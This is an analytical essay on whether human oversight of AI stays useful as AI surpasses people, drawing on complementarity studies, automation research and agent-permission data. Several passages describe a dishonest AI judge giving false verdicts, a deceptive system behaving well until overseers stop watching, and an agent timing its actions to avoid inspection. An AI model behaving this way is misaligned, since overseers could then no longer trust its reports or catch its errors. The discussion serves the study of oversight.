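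Choosing between the two answers worked no better than before. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. One rule chose Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 questions on which people could have corrected Gemini.

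The average includes some small successes. Across all the questions the researchers had set aside for testing, their best rule for combining Sonnet's judgements with those of unassisted people scored about 1 point higher than Sonnet alone. A rule that always chose correctly between the two would have scored 12 points higher than Sonnet.

Coefficient Giving helped to fund this study, which is a further reason to doubt that the funder rejects human-participant studies as a class.

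### Why the three studies don't show a trend

Someone could line up the gains from these studies, about 4 points in 2025, 0.4 in May 2026 and roughly 1 in October 2026, and conclude that people are becoming useless as AI improves. The figures don't support this:

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Best combination | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | not reported |
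| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues (test questions) | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The largest gain came with the most accurate AI. Unlike the others, that study used a task people could do well and an AI whose confidence indicated how likely it was to be right. The later studies used other models on harder and more varied questions, so they don't show how the gain on any one task would change as the AI got better at it.

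Shi and colleagues also chose questions that left room for improvement. They looked for question sets on which a model scored below 70%, and dropped several on which it did too well. On one dropped set, which tested finding backdoors in code, the model was right 95.8% of the time, so people could have added at most 4.2 points. The 12.7% therefore describes tasks that current models find hard, which are the ones where a developer would most want help. It doesn't estimate how much people could add to oversight in general.

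As AI judges make fewer errors, people have fewer to correct, so we can expect them to add less accuracy even without evidence of a trend. How quickly this happens on a given task is an empirical question, and it will become harder to answer, because researchers must know which answers are right to measure how much accuracy people could add. Jain and colleagues expect it to become more and more difficult to get such answers from experts, and suspect that on some subjects, such as moral questions, there may already be no good way to do so.

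### Different blind spots

Jain and colleagues ask whether people will still be needed once AI judges are clearly better than human ones. They give three reasons to keep people involved, and only the first depends on people being right where the AI is wrong.

People and AI fail in different ways, so one may still catch a system that has learned to exploit the other's weaknesses. Later data partly support this. Shi and colleagues measured how closely different judges' errors matched, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The score was 0.60 between the two AI models and 0.41 between a model and people. On seven of the eight sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate than people overall.

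So a developer who wanted a second opinion on Sonnet would have had more to gain from the less accurate judge. This is also some evidence for UK AISI's concern that, in automated research, many AI reviewers may share a mistake that none of them can detect. However, the comparison covers only two models, and a model from a third company might complement Sonnet better than Gemini did.

Part of the difference may also come from people being more cautious. Among the simpler orders to the household robot, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe orders that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe order that people correctly accepted. If people just refuse more often, a developer could get some of the same benefit by telling the AI to be stricter. That might be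 worth doing anyway in oversight, where a missed danger usually does more harm than a needless refusal.

None of these experiments tested the claim about exploitation, because no system was trying to get a bad answer past both the AI judge and the human raters. Training a system against their combined verdict would favour answers that fool the combination. Fooling the combination should be harder than fooling the AI alone, but only if the raters' verdicts stay independent. Raters who read the AI's answer first are more likely to share its mistakes, so this help could remove the protection they were supposed to provide, even though it makes them look more accurate.

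Second, an AI judge might be dishonest. A sufficiently capable one could understand that it is helping to train or monitor other systems and deliberately give false verdicts. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience of limiting the damage a dishonest person can do. Jain and colleagues conclude that nobody should fully trust such judges until people have better ways to monitor them.

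High accuracy in tests is weak evidence that an AI judge is honest, since a judge that meant to deceive its developers would have reason to be accurate until a false verdict served its aims. But this doesn't mean that people should give the verdicts themselves. A pharmacist who can't assess a new dosing program also can't tell from an AI's approval of it whether the AI is lying. She could do more good by testing the AI judge on programs in which she has planted faults, or by comparing its verdicts with those of an unrelated model. Her skill at designing such checks would then matter more than her skill at judging the programs.

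### Who decides what people value?

The third reason is that people have authority on some questions. According to Jain and colleagues, human preferences are an area where people are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans". Human values also change, and the researchers doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. If they are right, the limit set by the AI's error rate does not apply to these questions, because the right answer depends on what people decide.

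In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, judges had to say which of two replies from an AI assistant a user had preferred. Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time, and panels of three people were right 46.1% of the time. Neither result is clearly better than guessing, and the judges hadn't seen the earlier conversation, which the user remembered. The test is therefore poor evidence that AI understands preferences better than people do. But it does show a limit of the argument from values, because being human didn't give the panel members the user's authority over her own preference.

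A commenter raised a similar point when Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the work on the discussion forum LessWrong, in a post also called *Human-AI Complementarity*. The commenter objected that people aren't always accurate about their own values. They give different answers in different contexts, and on reflection may reject what they said or even prefer to let some other process decide.

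Bridgers answered for the team that their point was that people are the source of information about human values, however hard that information may be to get. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for thinking about it, the action can't be in line with human values. The team hadn't meant that any group of people would answer correctly under any conditions.

She described how people might write a constitution for an AI with the AI's help. Carefully chosen people would discuss questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in particular cases. The people would then criticise the draft, which could bring out exceptions they had forgotten to mention, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before.

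The commenter agreed that people are the source but disagreed that they would have to attend. A committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict before an important decision and act on that. If the prediction was accurate, the real meeting would be unnecessary. The commenter thought this might even be safer, since a prediction inside the AI's own decision process is less exposed to manipulation than a real committee.

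This is the most ambitious form of the replacement claim, because it replaces people even on questions where they have the final say. The team replied that some people would have to check what the AI had learned to know whether its predictions were accurate. They agreed that people could be much less involved once the AI passed, though someone would have to keep checking in case people's values changed or the system drifted. They were also wary of letting an AI ignore human disagreement because it supposedly knows best, and pointed out that a system able to predict people perfectly could also use that ability to deceive them.

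The two sides now disagree less about whether people have authority than about how often they need to use it. Suppose the hospital's new dosing program could prevent more strokes but cause more bleeding, and a committee of patients and doctors decides which trade-offs are acceptable. An AI predicts the committee's decisions. If the committee meets on 300 randomly chosen cases and agrees with the AI's prediction every time, the hospital can be fairly sure that the AI is wrong less than 1% of the time, because an AI that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of matching all 300 decisions (0.99³⁰⁰). After that, the AI could settle thousands of similar cases without a meeting.

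The test covers only the sort of cases that the hospital sampled, so it provides little evidence about a treatment unlike any the committee has considered, which is where Jain and colleagues most expect people to be needed. The members must also decide before they see the prediction, or they may agree with it for the same reasons that raters adopted Sonnet's mistakes. If the committee would decide 5% of cases differently had the cases been presented another way or the members slept better, a 1% error rate has no clear meaning until the hospital decides which of the committee's answers should count.

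## Evidence from automation and deployed AI, and the human factors reply

Even if an AI predicted the committee's decisions almost perfectly, someone would have to keep checking it for rare errors. Pilots and plant operators have had jobs like this for decades. Human factors researchers can therefore answer the transfer claim by pointing out that people have long supervised machines that do the work better than they could. Much of their research, however, explains why people supervise such machines badly.

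### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automating an industrial plant can make its operators more important but worse at their jobs. Engineers may automate a process because they consider the operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operators have to do the remaining tasks, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

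Bainbridge described how operators can lose the skills and knowledge they need to take over from automation. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without practice, so someone who has watched an automatic plant for years may handle it like a novice. Knowledge of the plant also suffers, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

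Operators who take over suddenly in an emergency also have to act without knowing what the plant has been doing, just when it is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find this out.

Operators can't stay ready just by watching closely. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

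Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking operators to monitor machines that make better decisions than they do. Such a machine works faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. An operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the machine because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging them either, so Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

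The pharmacist has the same task when she reviews the new dosing program. Bainbridge reached her conclusion by argument rather than experiment, so it doesn't depend on 1980s equipment. It holds wherever a machine outperforms the person monitoring it and that person can rely only on her own judgement. Human factors researchers and people who accept the transfer claim therefore agree about the hardest case more than their dispute suggests.

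Bainbridge also proposed remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to cover general problem-solving strategies. If operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can regain control of the plant.

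These remedies would help the pharmacist with the 60,000-line ordering system, because she could process some orders by hand each week and practise on old failures. They would help less with the dosing program, which has no manual version to practise because no one has ever set doses by its method.

### Watching a machine that seldom changes

Nine years later, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported how people's monitoring of a machine changes with its track record. In the study, 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The researchers told them the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any fault it missed.

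Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the system caught the same number in every block, 14 for some of them and 9 for the others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Both halves therefore had the same number of missed faults to find on average.

In the first block, the two groups did about equally well. After that, people with the changeable system did significantly better in every block, and from the fifth block on they caught more than 80% of the faults the system missed. People with the steady system kept missing most of these faults early on, and never caught up with the other group. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automatic system off without warning to simulate a total failure. People who had used the steady system then improved, but still did worse than the others.

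This experiment gives no direct evidence that people monitor less well just because a machine gets better. Among people with a steady system, those whose system caught 14 faults did not differ significantly in their monitoring from those whose system caught 9. Each group had only about six people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Monitoring did depend on whether the system's performance varied.

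The result may still apply to better AI, because a system that rarely fails gives its user long runs of consistently good behaviour. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency might limit performance even with automation that was at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this. Anthropic's permission study comes closer to that situation because each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Testers who had already seen fifty or more requests caught the dangerous command less often.

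Having other work to do also mattered. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. A company could therefore improve monitoring by giving its overseers no other work, though Bainbridge's half-hour limit would still apply. Someone using a coding assistant usually has other work, since she is trying to finish a project while deciding whether each step is safe.

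### Human factors researchers on advanced AI

Some researchers in the field have asked how far these lessons apply to AI. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, revisited Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She considers the original warnings still relevant and adds five ironies specific to AI, which takes over thinking as well as physical control. For example, she writes that people find it hard to understand AI, adapt to it and see its limitations.

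In *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (2023), Paul Salmon and colleagues argued that human factors should help shape the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. They thought such systems might threaten humanity's existence. Meredith Ringel Morris made a case for her own field, human-computer interaction, in *HCI for AGI* (2025). Both works argue about what researchers should do, and neither provides evidence that a particular finding will carry over.

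The oversight framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, is more specific about what a human overseer might achieve. She might take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, or detect its errors and decide whether to overrule it. The most demanding possibility is that she and the AI do better together than either would alone.

A growing capability gap should affect these aims differently. The pharmacist would probably first lose the ability to improve on the dosing program's decisions, and then the ability to recognise its errors. She might keep the ability to take over for much longer, because she could return to the old dosing method without understanding the new one. But she would need some sign that it was time to take over.

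Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs in order to intervene, including permission, relevant skills, willingness to act, and an action feasible at the time. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose can't help the patient if only the software supplier can stop the program. The group tested its framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down everyone's role showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which could happen however capable the system is.

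But Gaube and colleagues don't assume that older research covers everything. Signs of trouble in an AI system may be probabilistic, change over time, or appear only across many cases. When several AI agents work together, real-time human oversight may not be feasible, and developers might need to build in limits on the agents' actions before deployment. They leave open what society should do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

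### What people do when they supervise agents

AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, let researchers see whether the old problems with automation return. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that they have. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent for a long time weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires.

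Many Claude Code users reduce how often it asks for their approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. Almost all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Trust seems to grow with use as well as with the quality of the model. Anthropic's earlier study of agents found that experienced users approve everything automatically in about twice as many sessions as new users, though they also interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that agents are working steadily more independently, and gives growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product as likely reasons. Some of this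 is to be expected from the flight simulator experiment, since users have little reason to keep checking an agent that keeps behaving well.

People do examine some requests carefully. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to the individual commands that follow. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who reads the plan closely because they trust the agent to follow it could still miss a command that departs from it.

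Reviewers are also commenting less on code in AI research, where mistakes could affect later systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. When accounts that submit changes in bulk are excluded, people still reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, much as in early 2024. But by June 2026, their comments per line of code had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level for these changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

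Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Multiplying the two trends suggests that reviewers were writing perhaps 10% to 30% more comments in total, spread over about three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups of changes. One possible explanation is that reviewers had about as much attention to give as before but far more to read. They may also have had less to say because AI tools had already caught routine mistakes.

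For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. Among projects active throughout, it fell to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues also quote staff at AI companies, including Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that the volume of AI work may overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The pharmacist would have this problem with the ordering system, because she could follow any page of it but wouldn't have time to read them all. If Bodkin and colleagues are right, findings about workload and attention will be useful while AI systems help to build their successors, even if they later stop being useful.

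### When a machine approves the commands

Some companies have responded by asking people for approval less often. Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

The human testers in Anthropic's experiment would have added little to the check. They blocked only 6 dangerous commands that the check had allowed. If either the person or the check could have stopped a command, 89.6% of dangerous commands would have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

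Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each contained. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

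People still have a role in this arrangement, much like the one Bainbridge described. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A user who has grown used to not being asked then has to judge a case the machines couldn't resolve, possibly hours into a task she hasn't been following. Anthropic's experiment tested people who approved commands throughout a session, so it doesn't show how well someone in this position would do.

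### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's claim about fading skills is harder to test in AI oversight because the loss may take years to appear. Gaube and colleagues think that relying on AI can erode expertise even in safety-critical work, partly because people get less practice and feedback. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions. But writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during one task doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill.

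Experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues describe, are more relevant. Programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with AI help. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, skills they would need to check an agent's work. On average, it didn't make them significantly faster. These results concern people learning something new, so they are better evidence that novices may never acquire a skill than that experts will lose one.

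Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to protect overseers' skill and attention. People could regularly do the work without AI, take enforced breaks, or write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Companies could plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and stop people from approving work they benefit from. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test how much the ideas help with agents. Users may also dislike these measures, since early evidence suggests people prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

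### Will the warning signs still be there?

Attention and skill are of little use if an AI system gives no sign that something is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, introduces a report on technical methods for detecting such signs, including reading a model's written reasoning, watching its actions, examining its internal workings and following its messages to other AI systems. The report is based on interviews with 25 experts, a review of earlier research, and the institute's own analysis.

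The institute finds that these methods mostly work well on today's systems but depend on features future systems may lack. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, many models reason and store memories in text that people can read, and developers could replace both with formats that people can't. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on. Experts disagreed about how likely some of these changes were, including a shift from reasoning in text to reasoning in hidden internal states.

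In the report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) judge that oversight will probably get worse unless developers act, and that newer methods aren't ready to make up for the decline. Their ratings cover the period before AI fully automates AI research, and they say the ratings don't apply to substantially superhuman systems. They also note that AI systems are increasingly replacing people in reading other models' reasoning. Human fatigue matters less when an AI does the reading, but an AI monitor, like a person, still needs something informative to read.

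This is another reason to be cautious about the human factors reply. In the flight simulator, a fault moved a pointer on a gauge, and people missed it because they weren't looking. Better displays, breaks or alarms could have helped them, but wouldn't help an overseer whose system no longer produces visible signs of the fault.

### How far the autopilot comparison goes

An autopilot doesn't seek its pilot's approval, argue for its decisions or adapt to what the pilot tends to miss. Its errors are also usually visible, because the aircraft leaves its course or altitude. Each of these differences affects some findings more than others.

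The limits of human attention should remain despite all of them. People lose focus when they watch for a long time and see little go wrong, and both would happen with a superhuman system that seldom fails. The problem would be worse if the system meant to cause harm. In the flight simulator, variation in the machine's performance kept people alert, but a deceptive system could behave perfectly until its overseers stopped watching. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that an agent able to predict what people won't inspect could time its actions to avoid inspection.

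People should also lose skills when they oversee superhuman systems, because they get less practice as AI takes over more work, whatever the AI's motives. But the pharmacist can't lose knowledge of biology that no one ever had. For work far beyond human ability, the finding applies mainly to general skills, such as reading code or investigating why a test failed, and to the experts who would have to run the old methods if the new ones broke down.

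Organisational pressure depends even less on what the machine is like. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and that organisations may blame an overseer for failures she had no real power to prevent. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated check produced about 25% more code changes. It also says the payroll company Gusto adopted the check because constant approval requests were pushing engineers to bypass permissions entirely. A more capable system would probably increase this pressure, because each hour spent waiting for human approval would cost the company more.

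Pressure can also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Accountability might also make the pharmacist work harder on the dosing program, but extra effort wouldn't help her judge whether the biology was right.

Many remedies from automation research are less likely to carry over because they require someone to know what the machine should be doing. Bainbridge suggested displays that show operators the target values for a process. The hospital could display the normal range for each drug, but the dosing program would often depart from that range for reasons no pharmacologist understands. An alarm triggered by those departures would go off for good decisions as well as bad ones.

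Explanations are another weak point. A pilot can usually treat the altimeter's reading as independent of the autopilot's decisions. But an AI's explanation of its decision is more output from the same system, and may contain the same mistake. Mitchell and colleagues note that explanations can make people trust a system more than they should. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters benefited from seeing the evidence without the AI's reasoning, which is closer to giving them an instrument like the altimeter.

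Unlike an ordinary autopilot, an AI system can be trained on its overseers' approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve plans because the plans are fluent and easy to skim, developers count these approvals as successes, and training produces more such plans, which make careful review even less likely. This loop is a hypothesis, but vigilance research suggests that developers could weaken it by giving less weight to approvals from late in a long session, when people are likely to be paying less attention.

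Hidden errors also make it harder to learn from experience. After an aircraft accident, investigators can look for the cause and recommend changes. If the dosing program harms one patient in fifty thousand, the hospital may never notice that there is a problem to investigate. Bainbridge had already seen older automation hide faults too, when automatic controllers compensated for them. But her remedy was to design systems whose failures are obvious, which is much harder when nobody knows what a failure would look like.

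The findings that carry over best are therefore mostly about how oversight fails, which is consistent with failures generally being better evidence about stronger systems than successes are. Human factors research can give good reasons to expect that people will check a superhuman system too little, but weaker reasons to expect that any particular display, explanation or training course will fix this.

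### Should people stop trying?

A sceptic can accept all of this and conclude that people should give up overseeing such systems. If people can't stay attentive, lose their skills and face pressure to approve, studying them further may only confirm that an AI should do the job. For routine permission requests, the evidence favours giving the job to an AI. Human factors research doesn't imply that people should approve every command either. Bainbridge thought that failures developing within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, because no operator could work out what was happening in time.

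But the sceptic's conclusion depends on the findings carrying over, because otherwise studies of pilots and programmers can't show that people would oversee superhuman systems badly. Someone who uses those studies to argue for removing people has given up the transfer claim, at least for findings about attention, and is relying on the replacement claim instead.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to one version of that claim, that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They say it relies on future advances that nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also expect some failures to remain because agents have to serve people with conflicting needs. This reply is good for current systems but weaker for superhuman ones, since today's legal requirements for oversight don't show that people will be able to meet them.

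Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. Human review also fails that standard, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands. For tasks with a known answer, a company can compare human and AI review and use whichever does better. Neither the sceptics nor their critics have a comparable measurement for the harder cases, in which an AI reviewer might be dishonest or share the system's mistakes.

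Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people still understand the work they are responsible for. Independent experts would ask the people behind a piece of AI research to explain it without an AI's help. If they couldn't explain it, the company would have to pause the work and any release that depended on it. Auditors could examine a random sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits would have about a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷).

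No AI company has tried this proposal, and its grading rules need testing. It also excuses people from explaining why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can. If an AI based its research on ideas that no person could follow, its human colleagues would fail every audit, and the company would have to stop or grant a wider exemption.

Bainbridge considered a similar choice for plants that could fail too fast for a person to respond. She wrote that engineers should not build such a plant if they couldn't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The hospital could likewise keep the old dosing method, or limit the new program to small changes that doctors can reverse. Evidence that people can't oversee a system is a reason to consider these options as well as replacing the overseer.
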